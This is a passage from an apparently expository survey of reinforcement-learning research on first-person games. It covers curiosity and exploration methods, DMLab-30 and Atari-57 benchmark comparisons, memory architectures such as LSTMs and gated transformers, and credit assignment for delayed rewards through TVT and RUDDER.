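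To test the noisy TV, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. These are some of the scores in the very sparse version:

| Intrinsic reward | No TV | Noise changes by itself | Noise changes when the agent presses a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability, trained during play | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
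| True coordinates | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The reward based on true coordinates does not depend on what the screen shows, but the agent that used it still lost about 35% of its score. Covering part of the view therefore made the task harder to learn, apart from any effect on curiosity. The reachability agent lost about the same share, 36%, when the noise changed by itself, but 69% when the agent could change the noise. The method thus reduces the attraction of the television but does not remove it.

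### Curiosity in realistic 3D homes

By 2026, researchers were testing curiosity in 3D scans of real buildings, which are larger and more detailed than Doom mazes. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) trained agents on 800 scanned homes with curiosity as their only reward. The method of Pathak and colleagues failed there, with agents spinning on the spot or getting stuck on obstacles.

*Remember to be Curious* attributes this to forgetting in two parts of the system. If the forward model forgets a room, the room becomes surprising again and the agent earns another reward for going back. If the agent forgets where it has been, it cannot plan a route to somewhere new. To address the forward model's forgetting, the system keeps a 3D reconstruction of the home that grows with every image during an episode. It uses this reconstruction to render the predicted view from the agent's next position, and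 rewards the agent if the real view differs enough. The agent is a transformer, a network that can use a long series of earlier images and actions.

In homes it had never visited, the agent saw 74.9% of the reachable surfaces within 1,024 steps. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 74.6%, but it needed a depth sensor and built an explicit map. The best earlier method that used only ordinary images reached 68.9%. When the reconstruction kept only the last 64 frames, the agent wandered near its starting point. Replacing the transformer with a simpler recurrent network or shortening its memory also reduced exploration.

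These results suggest that curiosity in first-person games requires memory both to calculate the reward and to act on it. The reconstruction requires depth images and the exact camera position during training, though the finished agent needs neither. It also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, which rules out most games.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge was as hard for early agents as any first-person maze, although it shows each room from the side. The first level has 24 rooms, and many mistakes are fatal, whereas an agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can usually walk back. Pathak and colleagues found a similar obstacle in the 2D game Super Mario Bros. Their curiosity-driven agent got through about 30% of the first level and then failed at a pit that requires a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses.

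*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the first agent to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state. An earlier agent with a novelty bonus had explored 15 rooms but averaged 3,700 points. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The other learns to predict these numbers from the same observation. It predicts accurately on images similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image and earns the agent a reward.

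RND does not predict what happens next, so random events in the game do not keep its errors high. Burda and colleagues compared it with an otherwise similar agent that predicted the next observation. That agent averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 8,152 for RND and 4,753 for an average human player. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not reliably predict which room it would be in next, and the doorway acted as a noisy TV even in this 2D game.

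Given much more training, one RND agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. The agents usually failed to finish the level because it requires planning how to use the keys. There are four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to leave other doors closed and give up the points for opening them. RND rewards the agent for finding new sights nearby, but gives it little reason to save keys for much later.

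Some information is hidden in Montezuma's Revenge too, such as which doors are open in other rooms. Burda and colleagues expected a recurrent network to help. The recurrent network did worse than a network without memory when the discount factor for the game's reward was 0.99, but better at every scale of training they tried when it was 0.999. Memory may be of little use to an agent that discounts future rewards too heavily.

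### Go-Explore and its shrunken screens

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that curious agents fail for two reasons. They lose track of promising places once the novelty has worn off, and they add random actions on the way back to a distant place, so they often fail to get there. Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both problems directly:

1. It shrinks each game frame to a tiny grey image. Frames that give the same tiny image belong to the same cell.
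2. It keeps an archive with one saved game state for each cell, together with the actions that led there.
3. It picks a promising cell, restores the saved state and takes 100 actions chosen at random, with a high chance of repeating the previous one.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

This search produces recordings of successful play. A second stage uses them to train an agent that can cope with randomly repeated actions. The scores below come from Burda and colleagues and Ecoffet and colleagues:

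| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no intrinsic reward | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

Agent57 passed the human reference on these games at about the same time with a different method. Go-Explore scored far higher when Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by the character's room and position, the level, and the keys it held. Its average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

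The shrunken screens work on Atari because the camera stays still. The original *Go-Explore* (2019) reduced each frame to 11 by 8 pixels, with about eight shades of grey. In Montezuma's Revenge, such an image still shows roughly which room the character is in and where it stands, so two frames usually fall into the same cell only if the situations are similar.

With a first-person camera, the image no longer reliably identifies the place. If the view is 90 degrees wide, each of the 11 columns covers about 8 degrees. An agent turning on the spot could therefore produce a different tiny image every 8 degrees, or about 44 in a full circle, and add each to the archive as a separate cell for the same place. Coarser images would reduce this number but would also merge more places that look alike. If a new corridor falls into an existing cell, Go-Explore does not record it as new and may never explore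 beyond it.

Ecoffet and colleagues adjust the image size automatically, but their procedure only aims for a suitable number of cells and an even spread of frames among them. It does not test whether a cell corresponds to a place. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) similarly objects that shrinking suits only small images and that it is unclear how to apply it to partial observations. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) replaces the cells with a learned representation. For comparison, it also ran ordinary Go-Explore in a maze, dividing the agent's position into a 24 by 24 grid instead of shrinking an image. Each cell then corresponds to a place, but the search uses position information that a first-person player does not have.

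Returning to saved states carries over to first-person games more easily, because any simulator can save and restore a game whatever view it shows. But a recording from one maze is of little use in a maze with a different layout. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a version that walks back to a chosen cell instead of restoring it. With cells based on position, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge. In a first-person game, an agent that walks back also has to recognise when it has arrived, and a single image may not be enough to tell.

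### Demonstrations on eight first-person tasks

Human demonstrations can also help an agent find a distant reward. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues tested this in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), using eight first-person tasks in which the agent must reach a large apple. In Baseball, for example, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a tall stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through. The colours, shapes and positions of objects change in every episode, so repeating the actions from a demonstration will not work.

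Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task. The agent, R2D3, has a recurrent network and learns from a mixture of its own play and these recordings. Gulcehre and colleagues compared it with three others, all trained by them on the same tasks:

| Agent | Demonstrations | Recurrent memory | Learns from its own play | Tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D3 | yes | yes | yes | 6 of 8 |
| R2D2 | no | yes | yes | 0 |
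| DQfD | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | yes | yes | no | 0 |

R2D2 never received a positive reward on any task, despite at least ten billion steps of training. In one room it wandered almost at random, while R2D3 spent its time near the movable blocks long before it learned to solve the task. The demonstrations therefore helped mainly by guiding exploration. R2D3 did best when human demonstrations made up only a small share of each training batch. It matched or exceeded the human demonstrators on four tasks.

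DQfD failed on these first-person tasks, although it had been competitive on Montezuma's Revenge using demonstrations and a network without recurrent memory. The change of view is one possible reason. Another is that the first-person tasks vary from episode to episode, while Montezuma's Revenge always starts in the same way.

R2D3 failed on the two tasks that demand the most memory. In one of them, Remember Sensor, the agent sees a coloured sensor, walks down a long hallway and has to bring back a block of the same colour. People took 853 frames on average to finish the task. R2D3 trained on sequences of 80 steps, each lasting two frames, and used the first half of each sequence only to fill its memory. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect this gave it too little context.

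### How much comes from the reward and how much from the view

In My Way Home, most of the difficulty comes from sparse reward. Moving the starting point away from the vest stopped standard agents from learning the task, even though the view did not change. With a better intrinsic reward, even a network without recurrent memory solved this harder version.

In the DeepMind Lab mazes, the score of an agent without intrinsic reward fell from 27.0 to 8.6 when it no longer started in the same room as the goal. With a reward for visiting new map squares, the score fell only from 56.7 to 54.3. Both agents chose their actions from first-person images, so the view did not prevent the policy from learning to search a maze. But the reward for new squares was calculated from the agent's true coordinates, which a player cannot see. When the agent started outside the goal's room, this reward raised the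 score by 45.7 points. A reward based on reachability, calculated from images, achieved 70% of that gain, and one based on prediction error achieved 6%. Much of the harm from the first-person view therefore came from making novelty hard to measure.

Position also helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where Go-Explore scored about 40 times as much with cells based on position, keys and level as with cells based on shrunken screen images. Images are an imperfect measure of progress in 2D as well, although Go-Explore still beat the average human player using them in this game.

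A larger world also makes the target harder to find. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), an actor-critic agent found its target in 98.7% of unseen first-person mazes of 3 by 3 cells, but in only 23.6% of mazes of 8 by 8. The success rate of a method that plans routes on a map fell from 97.7% to 69.2%. As in the ViZDoom mazes of Beeching and colleagues, a larger maze is harder in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from these figures which one matters most.

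The first-person view matters more directly when the layout changes and the agent has to remember something it saw earlier. The agent without recurrent memory learned none of the eight tasks in Gulcehre and colleagues' study, even though demonstrations showed how to reach the reward. None of these experiments compares the same task in first person and from above, so they don't establish exactly how much of the difficulty comes from the view and how much from the distant reward.

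## The same agents on 57 Atari games and 30 first-person tasks

Running one learning method on a whole suite of each kind of game gives a broader comparison than My Way Home and Montezuma's Revenge can. Researchers at DeepMind have done this several times since 2018, using Atari-57 and DMLab-30, a suite of first-person tasks that the company built. The DMLab-30 tasks include foraging in natural-looking landscapes, finding goals in mazes, following written instructions, playing laser tag against scripted bots, and taking tests borrowed from psychology.

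### How IMPALA learns

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) describes a system for training a single agent on many tasks at once, which takes a great deal of experience. The system splits the work between actors, which play the game, and a learner, which updates the network. Each actor copies the latest policy, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends the learner its observations, actions and rewards, along with its LSTM state from the start of the sequence. The actors do not wait for one another, so the largest version handled 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as A3C on one machine.

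The drawback is that the learner's policy may be several updates ahead of the policy that produced a sequence. A correction called V-trace therefore weights each step by

ρ = min(1, π(a)/μ(a))

where μ(a) is the probability the actor gave to its action and π(a) is the probability the learner gives it now. If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the learner would now choose it with probability 0.1, the step counts for a fifth as much. The limit of 1 stops a few unusual actions from dominating an update. Without any correction, the average score fell from 229.2 to 94.9 in a task about finding goals in small mazes, and from 31.3 to 5.0 in laser tag against three opponents.

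### Two averages with different rules

Espeholt and colleagues trained a separate agent for each Atari game and each DMLab task. The Atari agents averaged 957.6% of the human score, and the DMLab agents averaged 44.5%. A single agent trained on all 30 DMLab tasks reached 49.4%, compared with 23.8% for a version of A3C with the same kind of network.

The DMLab mean counts every score above 100% as 100%, while the Atari mean has no cap, so the first two figures don't show that Atari was over 20 times easier. The Atari median was only 191.8%.

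The cap itself makes little difference to the DMLab figure, because the agents so rarely reached it. In the task scores that Espeholt and colleagues list, only one of the 30 separate agents beat the human reference. Recalculating the averages from those scores without a cap gives the DMLab columns of this table:

| | Atari-57 mean | Atari-57 median | DMLab-30 mean, no cap | DMLab-30 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
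| Separate agent for each task | 957.6% | 191.8% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| One agent for the whole suite | 176.9% | 59.7% | 52.8% | 52.6% |

With a separate agent for each task, the Atari median is about four times the DMLab median, a large gap but much smaller than the gap between the means. With one agent for the whole suite, the two medians are nearly equal.

The likely reason is that Atari games have little in common. Each has its own graphics and rules, and learning one can interfere with learning another. The DMLab tasks share a graphics engine and a set of controls, so an agent that learns to walk through a doorway in one task can use that skill in the next. Espeholt and colleagues found that the shared agent did better than the separate ones, especially on language and laser tag tasks. But part of its advantage came from tuning. The 49.4% agent belonged to a population of 24 whose training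 settings changed automatically as they learned. Without this tuning, one agent for all 30 tasks reached 46.5%, only two points above the separate agents.

The agents also differed in memory. The Atari agents received the last four frames and had no recurrent network, while the DMLab agents had an LSTM, so the comparison holds the learning method fixed but not the whole agent.

### Which first-person tasks were hard

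An average of about 50% could come from an agent that is mediocre at everything, but IMPALA's scores varied enormously from task to task. Here is the human-normalised score of the single agent on four tasks, before any cap:

| Task | Random | Human | Agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language_select_described_object | −0.1 | 389.5 | 593.1 | 593.2 / 389.6 = 152% |
| rooms_watermaze | 4.1 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 27.0 / 49.9 = 54% |
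| lasertag_one_opponent_large | −0.2 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 12.9 = 4% |
| rooms_exploit_deferred_effects_test | 8.5 | 85.7 | 11.0 | 2.5 / 77.2 = 3% |

All four tasks have a first-person view. In the first, the agent has to pick the object that fits a written description, and it gets frequent feedback. In the water maze, it has to find a hidden platform and then remember the way back. In the laser tag task, it has to find a single opponent on a large map before it can score. In the last task, an early choice is rewarded only later in the episode. In the two tasks with the weakest results, an agent that has just started training seldom gets a reward that it can connect with its own actions.

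The four laser tag tasks help to separate this problem from hidden information, because they vary the size of the map and the number of opponents. Three kinds of maze task also come in two sizes. These scores, again calculated from Espeholt and colleagues' figures, are percentages of the human reference:

| Task | Separate agents, small map | Separate agents, large map | One agent, small map | One agent, large map |
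|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, one opponent | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Laser tag, three opponents | 61 | 1 | 36 | 23 |
| Finding objects | 76 | 53 | 83 | 76 |
| Finding a goal | 78 | 42 | 94 | 64 |
| Finding a goal behind obstructions | 64 | 32 | 91 | 59 |

In laser tag, the agents did better against three opponents than against one, even relative to people, who also scored more when there were more targets. Adding opponents multiplies the number of possible states and puts more enemies out of view, so three opponents should have been harder if those were the main obstacles. But an agent that keeps running into opponents gets more chances to learn from a hit, so the frequency of reward seems to have mattered more in this game than either hidden information or the number of states.

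Larger maps lowered the scores in nearly every row but, as in the ViZDoom mazes, several difficulties grow together with the map.

Sparse or late reward does not explain every weak score. Both the separate agent and the shared one did no better than random play on psychlab_visual_search, in which the agent looks for a target among other shapes on a display. Little is hidden in that task, so the agents probably failed at perception or at learning what the task requires.

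Some of the low scores also reflect training settings. The main comparison used the same settings for all the separate agents, so it understates what IMPALA could do on a single task. In another experiment, Espeholt and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings on each of five tasks and averaged the best three. A smaller network scored 46.8 in the water maze (86% of the human reference), compared with 26.9 (46%) for the separate agent in the main comparison. In laser tag against three opponents on the small map, the smaller network scored 31.3, almost exactly the human score, compared with 19.1 for the separate agent.

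### R2D2 and out-of-date memories

IMPALA learns mostly from fresh experience. DQN and its successors reuse old experience through replay, which is harder to combine with a recurrent network. A replayed sequence usually starts in the middle of an episode, when the LSTM's memory would seldom be empty in real play. Hausknecht and Stone nevertheless started it with an empty memory. The alternative is to store the LSTM's memory with the sequence, but that memory goes stale because the network keeps changing during training. By the time the learner replays the sequence, the current network would have produced a different memory from the same images.

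Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, combined two partial remedies in their agent R2D2:

1. They stored each sequence together with the LSTM's memory at its start.
2. On replay, the current network started from this stored memory and ran through the first 40 steps without learning from them. This "burn-in" gave it time to replace the stale memory with a more current one. It then trained on the 80 steps that followed.

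Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues reported that R2D2 beat the human reference in 52 of the 57 Atari games, which no earlier agent had done. Its median score of 1,920.6% was about four times the previous best and ten times IMPALA's, although R2D2 trained for much longer than IMPALA.

R2D2 had no such lead on first-person tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists a capped DMLab-30 mean of 85.4% for R2D2+, a larger version adapted to these tasks, and 85.1% for IMPALA, both after 10 billion frames of training. The cap would hide any lead that R2D2+ had on tasks where both agents beat people, but below the human level the two were about equally good. A tenfold difference in the Atari median is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do in first-person tasks. Most of that difference comes from games where both agents are far beyond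 the human reference.

When Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the LSTM from R2D2, its scores fell on Atari as well, even in Breakout, where the whole playing field is on the screen. They suggested that training a recurrent network gives the agent a memory and may also help it learn a more useful representation of the current screen. In *V-MPO*, Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) took up this idea and gave their Atari agents a transformer that could use earlier frames.

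If this explanation is right, a drop in score after removing the LSTM does not prove that important information is hidden from the agent. The LSTM also does not help in every game, as Wang and colleagues' results on fully visible games showed.

### Replacing the LSTM with a transformer

An LSTM stores everything it remembers in a fixed-size memory, which it rewrites at every step. A transformer keeps a record of many earlier steps and computes which of them are relevant to each new observation. This should suit a first-person game, where an agent may need one particular image from a minute ago, but an ordinary transformer learned almost nothing on DMLab-30, averaging 5.0% of the human score after 10 billion frames.

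Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, made two changes to it:

- They moved a rescaling operation, called layer normalisation, so that information about the current image could pass from the first layer to the last without alteration.
- They added gates, which control how much each layer changes the information that passes through it. At the start of training the gates are nearly closed, so the layers change very little.

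The agent therefore reacts mainly to the current image at first and starts to use its record of the past as training goes on. Parisotto and colleagues argue that this order matters because an agent has to learn to walk before it can benefit from remembering where it has walked. The first change alone raised the score from 5.0% to 107.0%. With both changes, the gated transformer, or GTrXL, reached 117.6%.

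A three-layer LSTM trained in the same way scored 99.3%, which was 18.3 points below the gated transformer. With each task capped at 100%, the transformer scored 89.1% and the LSTM 84.0%, a gap of 5.1 points. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from scores above the human reference. The transformer had 66.4 million parameters and the LSTM 9.25 million, but a smaller transformer with 22.4 million still scored 111.5%.

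Parisotto and colleagues divided the suite into eight memory tasks, most of which involve finding goals or objects again in a maze, and 22 reactive ones. The gated transformer did substantially better than the LSTM on the memory tasks and only slightly better on the reactive ones, as would be expected if hidden information limits the LSTM.

The division is rough, however. The reactive group includes all the laser tag tasks, where it helps to remember where an opponent went, and psychlab_continuous_recognition, in which the agent has to recognise images it has seen before. Parisotto and colleagues acknowledge that memory can help in some of the reactive tasks.

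Two further tests varied the demand on memory more directly. In Memory Maze, the agent finds an apple, then reappears elsewhere in the maze and has to use landmarks to get back to it. Parisotto and colleagues trained each type of network with 25 different settings. Only the gated transformer reached the human score within two billion steps, with ten of the settings.

In the second test, Numpad, a simulated robot rolls over a grid of pads and has to discover and memorise the order in which to press them. It has no first-person view and receives its own position and speed as numbers, along with which pads it has pressed correctly. The LSTM did badly even on a two-by-two grid, and worse on larger ones. On the four-by-four grid, it remained well behind the gated transformer even after training for twice as long. Remembering a long sequence of events can therefore be hard for an LSTM even when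 there are no images to interpret.

The best earlier agent on DMLab-30 was MERLIN, which writes what it sees to a separate memory and reads it back when needed. This memory works only if MERLIN also trains on additional prediction tasks. MERLIN reached 115.2%, or 89.4% with the cap. The gated transformer matched these scores with a tenth of the training and no special memory system.

### How much comes from training time

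The low DMLab scores of 2018 were not a limit on what the method could do. Here are the capped means of the agents whose training budgets are known, from Hafner and colleagues and Parisotto and colleagues:

| Agent | Frames of training | DMLab-30, capped mean |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, one agent per task | 100 million per task | 31.0% |
| IMPALA, one agent per task | 1 billion per task | 66.3% |
| IMPALA, one agent per task | 10 billion per task | 85.1% |
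| R2D2+, one agent per task | 10 billion per task | 85.4% |
| LSTM trained with V-MPO, one agent for all tasks | 10 billion in total | 84.0% |
| GTrXL trained with V-MPO, one agent for all tasks | 10 billion in total | 89.1% |
| MERLIN | 100 billion in total | 89.4% |
| DreamerV3, one agent per task | 100 million per task | 71.4% |

IMPALA's score rose from 31.0% to 85.1% with a hundred times as much training. The camera and tasks stayed the same, so much of its early shortfall came from too little experience. But needing so much experience is part of what makes these tasks hard. On Atari, 200 million frames per game were enough for a median well above the human reference, while five times as many frames per task still left the DMLab-30 average at two-thirds of the human level.

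Sharing experience between tasks reduced the amount of experience needed. V-MPO, the method behind the LSTM and GTrXL results, is an actor-critic method that learns only from the better half of the actions in each batch and limits how far each update can move the policy. Song and colleagues point out that their single agent matched R2D2+'s average after 10 billion frames in total, a thirtieth of the experience, since R2D2+ had trained for 10 billion frames on every task.

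Song and colleagues also trained a single agent on all of Atari-57. Its median score across the games passed human level after about 4 billion frames, or 70 million per game. The DMLab agent had about 333 million frames per task, but its capped score still averaged only 84%. Atari therefore remained easier for a single agent learning the whole suite, although a median and a capped mean measure different things.

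DreamerV3 further reduced the training data needed by training inside a learned world model. On the first-person tasks, it scored higher with 100 million frames per task than IMPALA did with a billion. On Atari, with 200 million frames per game, it outperformed MuZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model, while using far less computing power. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for both suites, so an agent can do well on both without special adjustments for a first-person view.

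DreamerV3 still scored about zero in laser tag against one opponent on a large map, where IMPALA had reached only 4%. Using experience more efficiently does not help much when that experience contains almost no reward.

Research on the suite has since concentrated on its harder memory tasks. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) tests NE-Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3, on four DMLab tasks that combine sparse reward with a need for memory. The agent uses a transformer to predict its own internal description of the next image. After 50 million steps, it scored far higher than the other methods on all four tasks, with the same model size and amount of computing. Removing the transformer, or training the agent to describe the current image instead of the next one, eliminated much of the gain. The view and rewards stayed the same, so the improvement came from what the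 agent learned to represent and remember. However, four tasks are too few to update the suite's average.

### When a first-person view helps

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) found in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* that a first-person camera, despite the handicaps described so far, can help an agent apply what it has learned to new situations. They used IMPALA's method to train agents on the same task in a flat grid and in a 3D room.

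Hill and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions to lift each of ten objects, but to put only three of them on a bed. They then told the agents to put the other seven on the bed, which the agents had never done. In the grid version, the agent saw the entire room of nine by nine cells from above. In the 3D version, it saw the room in first person and had to control its movements and its gaze.

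To find out which difference mattered, Hill and colleagues added two versions of the grid in which the view moved with the agent. One showed only the five by five cells around it, and the other was wide enough to keep the whole room in view. These are the average success rates of five agents per version:

| Version | Can the agent see the whole room? | New instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view | yes | 40% |
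| Grid, small view centred on the agent | no | 60% |
| Grid, large view centred on the agent | yes | 64% |
| 3D room, first-person view | no | 63% |

The agents in the fixed grid and the 3D room both followed 99% of their training instructions and differed only on new ones. Most of that difference came from centring the view on the agent. Hiding part of the room did not help, since the agent did just as well when it could see the whole room.

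A centred view probably helps because it makes different situations look alike. With a fixed camera, an agent carrying a cup to the bed sees a different picture for each of the 81 cells it might be standing in. When the view moves with the agent, as it does in first person, a bed two steps ahead looks much the same wherever the agent is, so the agent can learn one rule for all those states. This is another reason why the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty.

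Agents with the small view took longer to learn and followed 93% of their training instructions, compared with 99% for agents with the fixed view. Finding an object took about 20 decisions in the 3D room and about six in the grid. Hill and colleagues' result is about how well an agent reuses what it has learned, so it does not contradict the evidence that first-person tasks take longer to learn.

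The many images that a first-person camera produces can also help a network learn. In another experiment, Hill and colleagues trained two networks to choose between two objects from instructions such as "find a red ball", then tested them on new combinations of colour and shape. One network received a single still image and answered "left" or "right". The other controlled an agent that walked up to the object in DeepMind Lab. The networks were otherwise almost identical, but the first chose correctly 80% of the time and the second 100%. Walking towards an object shows it from many distances and angles, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from.

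## Rewards that arrive long after the action that earned them

IMPALA's single agent reached only 3% of the human reference on the DMLab-30 task where the reward for an early choice comes later. Poor memory, poor exploration or the delay itself could each explain such a score. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced first-person tasks that help separate these causes, along with temporal value transport (TVT), a learning method for long delays.

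### Keys, coloured squares and apples

Their main tasks run in DeepMind Lab and have three phases:

1. In the opening phase, which lasts five seconds, the agent can do something that will matter later but earns nothing now.
2. In the apple phase, it spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples, which earn points but have no connection with the rest of the task.
3. In the final phase, it can earn a reward that depends on what it did or saw in the opening phase.

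In the key-to-door task, the agent starts in one of two small connected rooms, with a key in one of them. If the agent touches the key, it can open a door in the final phase and collect 10 points behind it. Otherwise the door stays shut and the agent scores nothing in that phase.

In active visual match, the agent has to look for a coloured square on one of the walls of the two rooms. In the final phase it sees four coloured squares and earns 10 points for choosing the one whose colour matches the first square, or 1 point for choosing any other. Passive visual match is identical except that the agent starts in a short corridor facing the first square, so it sees the colour whatever it does.

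Passive visual match requires memory, but the only action the agent has to learn, approaching the right square, comes a few seconds before the reward. In key-to-door, the agent hardly needs memory to act, since walking to the door is the best move with or without the key, but it has to learn that picking up the key led to a reward half a minute later. Active visual match requires both memory and learning from a delayed reward.

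The apples make this learning much harder. In the preprint by Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), each of 120 places holds an apple with probability 0.3, and each apple is worth 5 points. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25. The final reward is 10 points, less than half that standard deviation.

Hung and colleagues derived a formula for how clearly the final reward shows up in the training updates for the opening phase:

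signal-to-noise ratio ≈ S / (C × Var(apple reward) + N)

Here S is the squared size of the average update, N is the noise that would remain without apples, and C does not depend on the rewards. When the apple reward varies a lot, doubling its variance roughly halves the ratio.

The noise would be manageable if the agent were set up to compare episodes with and without the key. By the 8σ²/d² rule used earlier for unrelated rewards, about 50 episodes of each kind would reveal a difference of 10 points, provided the agent always used the key. But an ordinary agent starts without that comparison and has to learn which of its 75 decisions in the opening phase affected the total.

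A lower discount factor removes most of the apple noise, but it removes the final reward as well.

### How temporal value transport works

TVT builds on an agent with a large memory, the Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA). At every step, the RMA compresses the current image, its last action and its last reward into a list of 200 numbers, drawing on what is already in its memory. It learns to reconstruct the original inputs from this list, so that the list keeps useful details even before they help the agent earn rewards. It then stores the list in a new row of its memory.

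To read the memory, an LSTM produces a search key, which the agent compares with every stored row. The most similar rows receive the largest read weights, and the weights add up to 1. The agent uses what it reads to choose actions and to predict its future reward. TVT uses the same read weights to assign credit:

1. After an episode, it finds the moments when the agent read from memory strongly, as measured by a number that the LSTM produces with each search key. It ignores readings that mainly retrieve recent steps.
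2. For each such moment t', it takes the agent's prediction of future reward at the next step, V̂(t'+1).
3. It adds part of this prediction to the reward at every earlier step t, in proportion to the read weight w[t]:

   r(t) ← r(t) + α w[t] V̂(t'+1)

4. The agent then trains on the changed rewards in the usual way.

The factor α, which Hung and colleagues set to about 0.9, reduces the value slightly each time TVT sends it back. TVT changes the reward only at steps more than 1/(1 − γ) before the reading, which is 25 steps for their discount factor of 0.96. Ordinary learning can handle shorter delays. (The 2019 article prints this condition the wrong way round, but the pseudocode in the preprint has it right.)

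Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 40 and reaches the door at step 540. At the door, it predicts a value of 8 because the 10 points are about five steps away. It reads from memory with a weight of 0.6 on step 40 and 0.3 on step 39, when the key filled its view. TVT adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 8 = 4.32 points to the reward at step 40 and 0.9 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.16 points at step 39. An action at step 30 that brought the agent closer to the key is now followed by about 4.4 points of discounted reward. Without TVT, the final reward would contribute about a hundred-millionth of a point to that action's return.

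The agent reads its memory at the door because the reward it has to predict depends on whether it has the key. If it has no key, it should predict a value near zero, and TVT sends almost no value back. The prediction also excludes the reward from the apples, because the agent has already collected them. In the opening phase, the return that TVT trains on had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return.

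### What stopped the other agents

Hung and colleagues compared TVT with the RMA alone, with an LSTM agent, and with an LSTM agent that had an external memory but did not train on reconstruction. All of them learned to collect apples.

In passive visual match, the RMA learned to choose the right colour, while the plain LSTM agent did no better than chance. The RMA needed about the same number of episodes to learn this whether the apple phase lasted 0 or 60 seconds. So a long delay alone is not a great obstacle when the agent only has to remember something.

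Active visual match was different, and the results depended on how much the apples were worth:

- When apples were worth nothing, RMAs with discount factors close to 1 solved the task.
- With apples worth one point each, an RMA with a discount factor of 0.998 began to learn, but more slowly.
- At five points per apple, none of the three comparison agents learned to look for the square. An RMA with a discount factor of 0.96 scored about 4.5 in the final phase, compared with 3.25 for choosing at random, because it sometimes saw the square by accident.

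TVT solved the version with five-point apples, and learned it faster than the RMA learned the version with apples worth nothing. The rooms, the camera and the delay were the same in every version, so the other agents failed because of the unrelated reward.

Key-to-door gave a similar result, with only TVT learning to pick up the key reliably in the standard version. When the apple reward varied little, even an LSTM agent with almost no discounting could learn the task, so a large memory was not essential. Hung and colleagues also fixed the number of apples at 36, which kept the average reward the same but removed the variation for an agent that collected them all. Learning suffered much less than with a random number of apples, so the unpredictability of the unrelated reward mattered more than its size.

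TVT could also send value back more than once. In a five-phase task, the agent had to fetch a key, later use it to open a door and see a coloured square, and finally pick the matching colour, with apples to collect in between. Only the agent with TVT learned to fetch the key. In another task, the agent could touch three unfamiliar objects and learn from a flash of colour which were good and which were bad. The agent with TVT learned to sweep the room and usually touched all three, while the RMA touched about one.

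These tasks suit TVT well because the opening phase is short and the rooms are small, so an untrained agent sometimes finds the key or the square by accident. In Montezuma's Revenge, where even the first reward is hard to find, TVT was never triggered. TVT can also hurt performance when there is no long delay to bridge, because it may credit an irrelevant memory. On a task where the agent had to learn which way to look for each picture, it did slightly worse than the RMA alone.

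### Delayed reward in Bowling

Long delays also occur in 2D games that hide very little. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, addressed them by redistributing the reward within an episode. An LSTM reads the episode from the beginning and predicts the total score at every step. Each step then receives the change in this prediction as its reward:

r(t) = ĝ(t) − ĝ(t−1)

where ĝ(t) is the predicted total after step t. Suppose a game pays 10 points at the end, and the predictions are 3, 3, 8, 8 and 10. If the prediction before the first step counts as zero, the new rewards are 3, 0, 5, 0 and 2. The action at the third step gets its 5 points at once, and the total is still 10. When the last prediction is wrong, RUDDER adds a correction at the end, so that the total always matches the real score. The best policy therefore stays the same, which TVT does not guarantee.

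The LSTM could make good predictions without identifying the action that mattered. For example, if the screen shows that the player has a key, the LSTM can base its prediction on the key in the final frame. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore gave it the differences between successive frames, in which the key stands out only when the player picks it up. In Atari, they also gave it the current frame.

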